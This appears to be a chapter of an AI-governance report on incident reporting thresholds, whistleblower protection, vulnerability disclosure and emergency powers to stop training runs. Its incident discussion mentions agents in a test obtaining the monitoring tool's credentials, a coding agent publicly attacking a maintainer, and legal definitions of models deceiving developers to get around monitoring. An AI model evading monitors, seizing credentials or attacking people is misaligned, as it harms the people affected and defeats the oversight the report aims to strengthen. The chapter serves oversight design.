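### Watching preparations outside the developer

An attacker whom the developer can no longer observe may still need to buy supplies. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Matches are often innocent because vaccine researchers need some of the same material, so a person has to review the order and the customer together.

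Unlike account monitoring, this screening works whichever AI model the buyer consulted, including an open-weight one, and even if the buyer used no AI at all. It also happens late enough to show that the buyer is doing more than asking questions, but before the harm becomes irreversible. However, its protection depends on how many companies take part. If a company refuses an order and tells nobody, the customer can look for a less careful supplier. Comparing orders with known sequences may also miss new designs, which matters more as AI models get better at biology.

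Cyberattacks require fewer purchases, so defenders have no equally good place to monitor for them. They rely more on threat intelligence, information about who is planning attacks and how. Intelligence agencies may learn of an attacker's intentions, and security firms that guard many networks can recognise the same intruder in several of them.

As with the signs before the Hugging Face break-in, these observers' findings are more informative when combined. Suppose the joint laboratory closes an account because of a worrying series of biology questions, and a week later a DNA company turns down an order from the same person. Someone who received both reports would have good grounds to call the police. The laboratory therefore needs to send its report to a body that also hears from suppliers, and to include enough about the user's identity for that body to connect the two reports.

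### When the alarm helps the attacker

Passing on a warning can also alert attackers. This happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, after researchers found two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of a flaw in PHP in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every possible repair had drawbacks. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and Calif, a security firm that had been auditing PHP, independently reported that the same underlying problem was exploitable. The foundation made the repair its top priority and planned to publish it on 22 October.

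The flaws stayed secret for 70 days, until their official identification numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that a post on a technology forum also described how serious the flaws were and which versions they affected. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and that the software company Chainguard released the repaired version early. This allowed attackers to find the flaws by comparing the repaired version with the old one.

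The foundation released the fix a day earlier than planned, and WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) had notified site owners by 13:44 UTC on 21 October. For nearly 23 hours, then, attackers knew where to look and most defenders had no fix to install. The foundation says it couldn't have released the fix sooner because it was still packaging it.

However, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, three days before the leak, and says that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. Whoever made the early attempts had either found a flaw independently or heard about it privately. Attackers can also learn as much from an official release as from a leak. This is a lasting problem for owners who don't update, and Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about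 half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking, although Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that 24 firewalls were compromised and a network linked to the US government was breached. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. We can't tell from the limited damage, because hurried patching and the decision to take hundreds of sites offline may have prevented more.

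Secrets become harder to keep as more people share them and as time passes. If n organisations know a secret and each has a small chance q of leaking it on any day, the chance that it survives t days is about exp(−nqt). If q were one in a thousand (an invented figure), twenty organisations would have only a 25% chance of keeping a secret for 70 days. If only five of them knew for the first 56 days and the other fifteen were told for the last 14, the chance would rise to 57%. Overseers should therefore tell people only when those people have something to do, and should prepare a response that can start early if the secret leaks.

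### Warning without revealing the weakness

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar problem on a larger scale later in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public.

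The companies could withhold so much because defenders can protect themselves without knowing the weakness. They can do this by switching to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December, the US government called for a faster switch. With PHP, by contrast, the fix showed attackers where the flaw was. An overseer that can name a safe alternative can warn people early while revealing little about the weakness.

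Secrecy also has to last longer here. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may be slower. Meanwhile, someone else may find the same weaknesses, as the two companies did independently of each other. The companies argue that this risk is a reason to keep testing, because adversaries will do such research anyway and defenders benefit from finding weaknesses early.

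Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two findings openly. One significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved attacks on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so an attacker had little to gain from reading about them. The decision to publish a finding should depend more on whether anyone could use it to do harm before defenders are ready than on how impressive it is.

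Withholding details has drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the companies and the government tried to calm them. Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are. They also can't check whether the companies reported them "promptly", because the companies are withholding the exact discovery dates too. An independent overseer should receive those dates in confidence.

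The warning may already be too late to protect some messages, because spies can record encrypted traffic today and read it once they can break the encryption. Switching to stronger encryption later won't protect the copies they already have.

The joint laboratory would also have to decide which government to tell first. Any member that learned of such a weakness could use it to read the others' messages before they switched systems. Telling one member first gives it that advantage, while telling all of them at once makes a leak more likely. The council could have the laboratory tell every member on the same day which systems to replace, but share the mathematical details only among the few researchers who found the weakness.

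## Deciding who must report, what, and at what threshold

An overseer that relies on complaints can respond to a warning sign only if someone reports it, and the people at a frontier developer who are best placed to see such signs also tend to have the most to lose by speaking. The overseer therefore has to decide whose complaints to rely on, who must report, and how strong a sign must be before they have to report it.

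### Who could complain

This table is a rough guide to the main complainants.

| Complainant | What they see | Why they may stay silent | Why they may exaggerate | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Logs, test results, staff reports | Bad publicity, delays, lawsuits | To look responsible, or to bring rules down on smaller rivals | Confidential reports, leniency for prompt ones |
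| Staff | The details of their own team's work | Fear for their job or shares | To win an internal argument | A ban on retaliation, an anonymous channel |
| Outside testers | The model's behaviour in tests | Hope of another contract, fear of a lawsuit | A dramatic finding attracts attention | Legal protection, access the developer can't withdraw |
| Victims | The harm itself | They may not know that AI was involved | To win compensation | A channel open to the public |
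| Other governments | Intelligence about thieves and attackers | To protect their sources | To slow a rival's project | A confidential channel |

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls the central difficulty "detection asymmetry". For most kinds of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see a hazard before it causes harm, and developers have the least incentive to report it. Outsiders who could assess the harm never see the event that led to it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting by developers has to be compulsory.

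Outside testers could fill some of the gap, but the law does little to protect them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggested safe harbours, which protect outside testers from legal action over their research. California's frontier AI law cites that report but contains no safe harbour.

### When to believe a complaint

Many complainants have an interest in the outcome. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, used a simple model of an election to work out when such people are still useful. In the model, voters decide whether to keep an official, and a third party, called a sentinel, may tell them about her mistakes. The sentinel can be a neutral party who reports whatever he finds, a challenger who gains whenever the official looks bad, or an interested party who wants one particular policy whatever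 the facts.

Voters who can't check the evidence can believe only the neutral sentinel. They learn nothing from the challenger's accusation, because he would accuse the official whether or not she had blundered. The challenger becomes very useful when voters can check the evidence, because he publishes every mistake he can prove and the official publishes her successes, so all the available evidence comes out. An interested party is still a problem, because the official can keep him quiet by adopting his policy, and then both have a reason to hide bad news about it.

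The model assumes unusually rational voters, but its logic also applies to AI. A rival developer corresponds to the challenger, and a member government that wants the joint laboratory to slow down, whatever the laboratory's safety record, corresponds to an interested party. The overseer can use complaints from either if it can check them, so it should require the laboratory to keep logs that the overseer's own staff can read. If a foreign government then warns that thieves are inside the network, the staff can check the logs even if that government won't reveal its source.

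### How complaints bias an overseer

Even accurate complaints can mislead an overseer if they come mainly from one side. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, argue that politicians who receive outside information unevenly also control agencies unevenly, which makes regulation biased and inconsistent. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, find the same effect when the information is too coarse for the complexity of the problem. An alarm that is only on or off, for example, gives the same signal for a strange log-in and a half-finished theft. An overseer that responds to both the same way will be too harsh on the first or too mild on the second.

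Officials' concern for their own reputations can add to the bias. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulated company that knows its true costs and a regulator that has only an imperfect estimate of them. The company threatens to publicise any mistake that hurts it and keeps quiet about mistakes in its favour. Able regulators still follow the evidence, but less able ones are sometimes generous regardless, because nobody will expose a generous mistake.

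Leaver tested this on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Longer terms of office should make commissions tougher if regulators mainly fear for their reputations, but more lenient if companies mainly control them through bribes, since a bribe buys more from someone who stays longer. The data fitted the reputation explanation. An extra year in the term was associated with more price reviews when costs were falling, and with savings of about $20 a year for an average household.

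An AI overseer faces similar pressure. A developer that has to stop a training run needlessly will complain loudly, but the public may never learn of a warning that the overseer ignored. Suppose an official judges such cases correctly 70% of the time and concludes from the evidence that a run should be stopped. If every needless stop becomes public, stopping the run carries a 30% risk of embarrassment. If only one in five wrongly ignored warnings becomes public, doing nothing carries a 14% risk, even though it is the wrong choice 70% of the time. In Cameron and Gordon's model, a weak official in this position will do nothing.

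Regulators can also be too cautious. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about withholding a good one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI overseer might be too lenient until the first disaster and too strict afterwards. Long terms of office and regular reviews that check equally for ignored warnings and needless stops should help. Reports should also grade the severity of an event and the strength of the evidence.

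### What protects staff who speak

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bans frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers or violations. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency and reporting rules. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the provision doesn't mention journalists or foreign governments.

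Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and update the complainant every month. They must share complaints each quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom the complaint accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

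The main weakness is that these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices a large outgoing data transfer may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law, and a developer that keeps quiet about a theft of its weights may not be breaking any law.

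New York offers whistleblowers less protection. An early State Senate draft of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits whistleblower protections.

The joint laboratory would need its own rules, particularly for staff on loan from member governments, whose careers depend on officials at home. A duty to report can protect them, because an engineer who has to report every unexplained transfer isn't accusing anyone, and a government would find it harder to call the report disloyal.

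### What the law requires developers to report

California and New York use almost the same definition of a reportable event but set different deadlines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
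| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Are stolen weights reportable? | Only if death or bodily injury results | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the fines from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

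Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. The first is access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

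Only the deception rule can apply before anyone is harmed. The 24-hour limit doesn't fix this, because it covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident and also pose an imminent danger. A developer could discover that a terrorist group had copied its best model and have no duty under either provision to tell anyone until somebody died or was injured.

Gomez and colleagues reach the same conclusion about California, but they appear to quote the wrong definition. They state that stolen weights count if "death, bodily injury, or property damage" follows, which matches the definition in the law's whistleblower chapter. The chapter that sets the reporting duty leaves out property damage, so the duty is even narrower than they suggest.

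New York nearly adopted a reporting trigger that applied before harm occurred. The early draft made the theft or escape of weights reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the act still covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights. On 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated. It replaced that wording with California's. New York therefore covers the same small set of events as California, but with a much shorter deadline.

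One argument for making harm a condition of reporting is that an injury is easier to establish than a risk, so developers know what they have to report and officials receive fewer reports. Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries could reveal a danger that builds slowly, but three months is far too long for a theft that takes ten days.

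The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. As Gomez and colleagues read it, all four of its categories of "serious incident" require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A separate code of practice puts the reporting duty into effect for general-purpose models. Its deadlines depend on the kind of incident, and its requirements for the companies that sign it can go beyond the Act's definition.

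Neither American law would have done much about OpenAI's slow notice of the Medicare breach. OpenAI took 29 days, which would have exceeded both deadlines, but the breach probably wasn't reportable because nobody was injured. The fines are also small for the companies concerned. A developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, and bad publicity could easily cost such a company more than $1 million.

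New York's act might not cover the joint laboratory at all, because it applies to a "person", which it defines to include only individuals and nongovernmental bodies. The laboratory's council should write the reporting duty into the founding agreement.

### Ten incidents against eight criteria

To find out whether reporting rules catch the incidents they should, Gomez and colleagues designed a set of rules and applied it to ten real cases. Their rules decide when an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

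1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does it fall outside the rules' scope, for example because it was military?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take model weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these requires immediate escalation, even if nobody has suffered harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
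5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (levels 4 and 5 on a five-level scale)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or discards it.

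| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage using Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Risk signal below the threshold for escalation |
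| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked, cross-border and irreversible |
| Websites that fed Russian propaganda into AI training data | Escalate | Linked, cross-border and irreversible |

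The rules worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear AI role. They also covered the Moltbook case, in which little harm had occurred but the potential harm was severe. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens.

They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate only level 2 or 3, so the case qualified only after the assessors grouped them. The paper's account of severity isn't entirely consistent, though. It reports that grouping raised both the deepfakes and the psychological harm above the severity threshold, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm.

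The ricin case is the most worrying for catastrophic misuse, but the rules discarded it at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Investigators often won't know whether it did in the first days after an arrest, when a developer could still look for the suspect's accounts and preserve the records. When AI's role is unknown, it would be safer to ask the developers.

Ten incidents that the researchers chose themselves can't show how often such rules would fail in general, and the paper acknowledges that assessors might disagree about individual cases. Its explanation of why rules miss incidents is more useful than the score. A trigger works only if somebody collects the necessary data and the rule defines the event clearly.

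Besides the demand for confirmed harm, Gomez and colleagues find three common faults in current rules. The rules assess incidents one at a time, and their thresholds are hard to test, such as "serious harm to a person's health", or so high that they miss moderate harm. The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, use more practical tests, such as whether a computer failure affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours.

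The last fault is that the rules are written for separate events, although some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alarm triggered by any such harm would sound constantly. Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the rate or severity changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. The same method would suit minor rule-breaking by AI agents.

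### Reporting before anyone suffers harm

Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. The theft of a model's weights clearly meets the first and last conditions. The developer knows that someone has taken a copy but can't see what the thief does with it.

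The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations offer a precedent for setting a reporting threshold. Governments must notify the WHO of even one human case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza. Local health officers therefore only have to recognise the disease, not predict whether it will cause an epidemic.

An overseer can make a similar list for AI. But the requirement that severe harm be likely is too strict for the worst dangers, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify acting.

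### How likely the danger must be

Suppose an alarm has probability p of being real. Acting on it costs C whether it is real or not. If it is real, acting has a chance q of preventing a loss L. The expected benefit of acting is therefore p × q × L, and acting is worthwhile if this exceeds C, which means that

p > C/(qL).

Suppose that stopping a training run costs $50 million, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and stopping has a 50% chance of preventing it. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability of a catastrophe is above a threshold of 0.1%, which is $50 million divided by the $50 billion that stopping would save on average if the alarm were true. The overseer should stop the run even if the alarm has a 99.8% chance of being false.

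If the developer expected to bear only $1 billion of the loss itself, it would set a much higher threshold of 10%. Even an honest, well-run company could therefore ignore an alarm that the public would want it to act on, which is a good reason not to let developers decide what is serious enough to report.

The threshold also depends on how quickly the overseer acts. If the overseer is so slow that stopping has only a 5% chance of preventing the loss, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. A slow overseer therefore needs much stronger evidence to justify acting, and waiting for that evidence delays it further.

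True precursors of a catastrophe are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one event in 10,000 is a true precursor, and a detector catches 95% of true precursors but also flags 1% of other events. Among 10,000 events, it will raise an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is 0.95/100.94, or about 0.9%.

That is nine times the threshold of 0.1%, so acting on every alarm is still worthwhile. Doing so costs about $5 billion and prevents an expected loss of $47.5 billion, but it also causes about 100 false stops. If the laboratory has 10,000 such events a year, it will stop work about twice a week, and its director will soon look for ways around the rule. For the slow overseer with a 1% threshold, the same alarms would not justify a stop.

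A second check is worthwhile only if it is fast and almost never dismisses a real danger. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms, the number of false stops falls from 100 to five and the laboratory saves about $4.75 billion. But if it also wrongly dismisses one real alarm in ten, the expected loss rises by about $4.75 billion, which cancels the saving. The same happens if the check never dismisses a real alarm but takes long enough to cut the chance of prevention from 50% to 45%.

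All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true base rate, so an overseer should repeat the calculation with a range of values. If the loss is ten times smaller, for example, the threshold is ten times higher.

### Too many alarms

Reporting an event costs far less than stopping a training run, so the threshold for reporting should be much lower. If a report costs $50,000 in staff time and determines whether anyone acts, the same formula gives a threshold of a one in a million chance that the event is a true precursor. Each of the 10,000 events has a one in 10,000 chance, so all of them would qualify, and the practical limit is how many reports people can read properly.

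People who receive many false alarms start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Cameron and Gordon describe research on American courts that found a similar problem. A lower-court judge can dissent to alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling, but if she dissents over every small deviation, the Court may stop paying attention. Frequent false alarms may also help explain why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June.

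Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive detector less effective. Suppose a new setting catches 99% of true precursors instead of 95%, but flags 5% of innocent events instead of 1%. Alarms rise from about 100 to about 500. If staff used to follow up 90% of alarms properly and now manage only 60%, the share of true precursors that are both flagged and properly followed up falls from about 86% to 59%.

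Grouping related events reduces the number of reports without discarding information. DORA requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping AI incidents by a shared technical fault, model capability or context, with a different time limit for each.

Grouping also makes weak signs more informative. Suppose a certain kind of failed log-in happens by accident once every two months on average, but four times a month during an attack. If these failures occur at random, a month with at least one is about 2.5 times as likely during an attack as in normal times, and a month with at least three is about 53 times as likely. Requiring an urgent report after the first failure in a month would cause a false alarm in 39% of normal months, while requiring one after the third would cause a false alarm in about 1.4%.

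The developer shouldn't have sole control over how incidents are grouped. It could split one large incident into several small ones to stay below a threshold, or put a serious event in a batch of trivial ones. The overseer should be able to see the individual entries and regroup them.

### Learning from near misses

A near miss can reveal a weakness before it causes harm, but only if someone discloses it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted that the AI incident databases of the time recorded actual harms but not near misses. They proposed that developers report both kinds of incident to governments, other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive each other's reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part. Commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models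 would go only to governments.

In 2026, Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that required near-miss reports. Other industries have had such rules for years. International aviation rules require countries to investigate serious near misses without assigning blame, because pilots who expect punishment hide their mistakes. For AI, an overseer could promise not to punish people for honest mistakes they report promptly, while punishing concealment heavily. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate wrongdoing, or an insider could report his own failed theft and escape punishment.

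The number of reported near misses can rise even when the danger isn't growing. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the count also depends on how widely people use a system and how willing they are to report. They compared press-based records of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The press-based database held only 75 incidents from more than ten years, and reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. California also records the miles driven, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile.

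An overseer of AI agents should ask for the number of near misses per million agent runs. If near misses double while runs quadruple, the rate has halved. If the rate suddenly falls to zero, the overseer should visit, because staff may have stopped reporting.

### A reporting list for the joint laboratory

The laboratory's founding agreement could contain a short list of events like this one. None of them requires harm to have occurred.

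| Event | Who must report it | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Security staff | Any unexplained copy, or any attempt that gets past one control | 1 hour |
| Tampering with monitoring or logs | The engineer on call | Any attempt by an agent or a person | 1 hour |
| Unauthorised access by an agent | The engineer on call | Any success, or a third attempt with the same cause in 30 days | 1 day |
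| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | Staff who watch for misuse | Any answer that an expert thinks could give serious help | 1 day |
| Other near misses | Anyone | Any event that could have led to one of the above | 1 week, grouped by cause |

The deadlines should run from when someone first has reason to suspect the event, as in New York, because a developer can spend weeks deciding whether it has "discovered" something. The first report needs only the time, the system involved and what the person saw. Each report should go at the same time to the director's duty officer and to an official outside the director's control, so that no manager can hold it back.

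## Deciding in advance what an alarm sets off

Even if a report reaches the joint laboratory's duty officer within an hour, it may achieve nothing, because someone still has to decide how to respond. OpenAI's on-call staff had an accurate alert on 27 June and let the test continue. An overseer can speed up such decisions by deciding in advance which events call for which response, who may order it and how long it lasts.

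### Stopping a model takes seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards as of November 2026. According to a Japanese news report on them, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

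In July, OpenAI's responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to begin stopping the runs. The switch's 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the instruction, not from the alert. But if the switch works that fast, an overseer that needs hours to respond spends nearly all of that time checking and deciding.

Settling powers in advance shortens both steps. Nobody has to find out who is in charge, call a meeting or argue about acceptable risk after an alarm. The officer can also stop the run first and check afterwards, so checking no longer delays the stop.

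Engineers also have to build the switch and a list of every running model before anyone needs them. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a new tool, Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The July agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool, so a tool like Control Room has to run on systems that the agents can't reach.

### Five responses

The joint laboratory's founding agreement could provide for these responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

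| Response | Who may order it | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence: copy the logs and block their deletion | Any staff member | 90 days | The council's investigators |
| Tighten access: withdraw credentials, lower the traffic limit | Security officer on call | 7 days | Duty officer, the next day |
| Stop one run: freeze it and save its state | Any staff member for 1 hour, the duty officer for 72 hours | Up to 72 hours | The council, before the time runs out |
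| Isolate the weights: disconnect the servers that hold them | Security officer on call, or an automatic cut-off | 24 hours | A panel of three council members |
| Halt the laboratory: stop all training, testing and use of models | The same panel | 7 days | The full council |

Staff can skip milder responses when an alarm is serious enough. An unexplained copy of the weights justifies isolating the weights at once, while a single odd log-in may justify only tighter access. Staff should nearly always preserve the evidence too, because the other measures can destroy it. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, it wiped the agents' message board, which investigators could have used to learn what the agents were doing.

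Isolating the weights is less disruptive here than at a company with millions of customers, because the laboratory serves only its own researchers, so one security officer can order it. The official outside the director's control, who receives every report at the same time as the duty officer, should also be able to stop a run. Otherwise a director could prevent a stop by pressuring one subordinate.

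*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that any staff member be able to have a run stopped. The paper considers what would happen if the US government brought the development of artificial general intelligence into a single project under its control, and draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. A junior engineer who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could ask one designated person to stop the run, and nobody else would have to agree. Senior staff would take turns in that post and wouldn't interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

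The engineer then justifies the stop to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat is credible, the report goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board makes the final decision.

Hastings-Woodhouse draws precedents from Toyota, where anyone on a production line may pull a cord to stop it, and from construction, where many firms let workers refuse a job they think is dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because a car plant can find a loose bolt in minutes, while it may take weeks to learn why a model behaved strangely. She also acknowledges that a saboteur could pretend to have a safety concern. Requiring senior approval after the first hour means that a saboteur acting alone could delay the project by only an hour at a time.

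### Why it can pay to stop before anyone is sure

The economic argument for acting on an unconfirmed alarm comes from two 1974 papers about the environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a piece of wilderness whose value is uncertain. Wilderness can't be restored once it is developed, so if people will learn more in the meantime, waiting preserves a choice. Keeping that choice open has a value, called option value, even to a planner who doesn't mind risk. A planner who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving will therefore develop too much. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the "irreversibility effect".

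For the laboratory, letting a dangerous run continue is like developing the wilderness, and pausing it is like leaving the wilderness alone. In the earlier example, abandoning a run costs $50 million and has a 50% chance of preventing a $100 billion catastrophe. Suppose, however, that the alarm has only a 0.05% chance of being real. Abandoning the run would then prevent an average loss of $25 million, which is less than the $50 million it costs. If the director's only choices were to abandon the run or continue it, she should continue.

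Suppose she can pause the run for 72 hours at a cost of $2 million, which gives staff enough time to find out whether the alarm is real. She will abandon the run only if they confirm it. The pause still prevents an average loss of $25 million but costs little more than $2 million, so its net benefit is about $23 million. By the threshold formula, abandoning the run is justified if the alarm has at least a 0.1% chance of being real, but pausing is justified at only about 0.004%, or one in 25,000.

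The figures are invented, and the argument depends on three conditions. First, staff have to learn something during the pause. If their check would detect only 60% of real dangers, the pause is still worth about $13 million, but if nobody investigates, the laboratory loses $2 million. Second, the pause has to stop the danger, and freezing a training run won't stop a thief who is already copying the weights. Third, the laboratory must be able to resume where it left off, which it can do if it saves the state of the run.

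### Ten days or four hours

Suppose the joint laboratory's council has to meet and vote before anyone can stop a run, which takes ten days from the first sign of trouble. Under the alternative rule, staff report within an hour, and the duty officer needs three more hours to review the report and stop the run. The table compares the two rules. The percentages apply if the length shown for the window is only an average and the window can close at any moment.

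| Warning window | Council alone | Duty officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 days late (under 0.01%) | 20 hours to spare (85%) |
| 1 week | 3 days late (24%) | Almost 7 days to spare (98%) |
| 1 month (30 days) | 20 days to spare (72%) | Almost 30 days to spare (99%) |

The council can handle dangers that take a month to develop, although if that time varies, it would act too late in more than a quarter of cases. Against faster dangers, the duty officer is the only real protection.

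But the officer's power runs out after 72 hours, and the council may still need another week to vote. Suppose the window is exactly one week and the danger does not advance while the run is stopped. The officer stops the run four hours after the first sign, with 164 hours of the window left. The run restarts 76 hours after the first sign, and the harm comes 164 hours later, on day ten, just as the council is due to vote. With a one-day window, the harm comes on the fourth day. The officer has only postponed the harm unless staff find and fix the cause within the 72 hours.

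The temporary power therefore has to last at least as long as it takes to make the permanent decision. Each government could keep a deputy on call so that the council can vote by secure video within 72 hours. Alternatively, the stop could continue until the council votes to lift it.

The default determines which side needs the votes. Suppose the council has nine members and needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, to act. Any four members can then restart the run by refusing to extend a stop that would otherwise expire, or keep it stopped by refusing to lift a stop that would otherwise continue. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority to resume training after a pause, because resuming may be irreversible. She would also have the technical team first present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe.

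That is a good rule for the first few weeks. If it applied indefinitely, four governments could close the laboratory without ever winning a vote. The agreement could say that after 30 days a stop continues only if a majority of the council votes for it.

### What stops cost, and who might misuse them

The laboratory in the earlier example had about 100 false alarms a year. A 72-hour stop for each would take up 300 days. If a second check removed all but five, the stops would take 15 days. A laboratory that acts before confirmation therefore needs investigators who can clear most false alarms within hours, so that few stops last the full 72 hours.

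Rivals keep working during a pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

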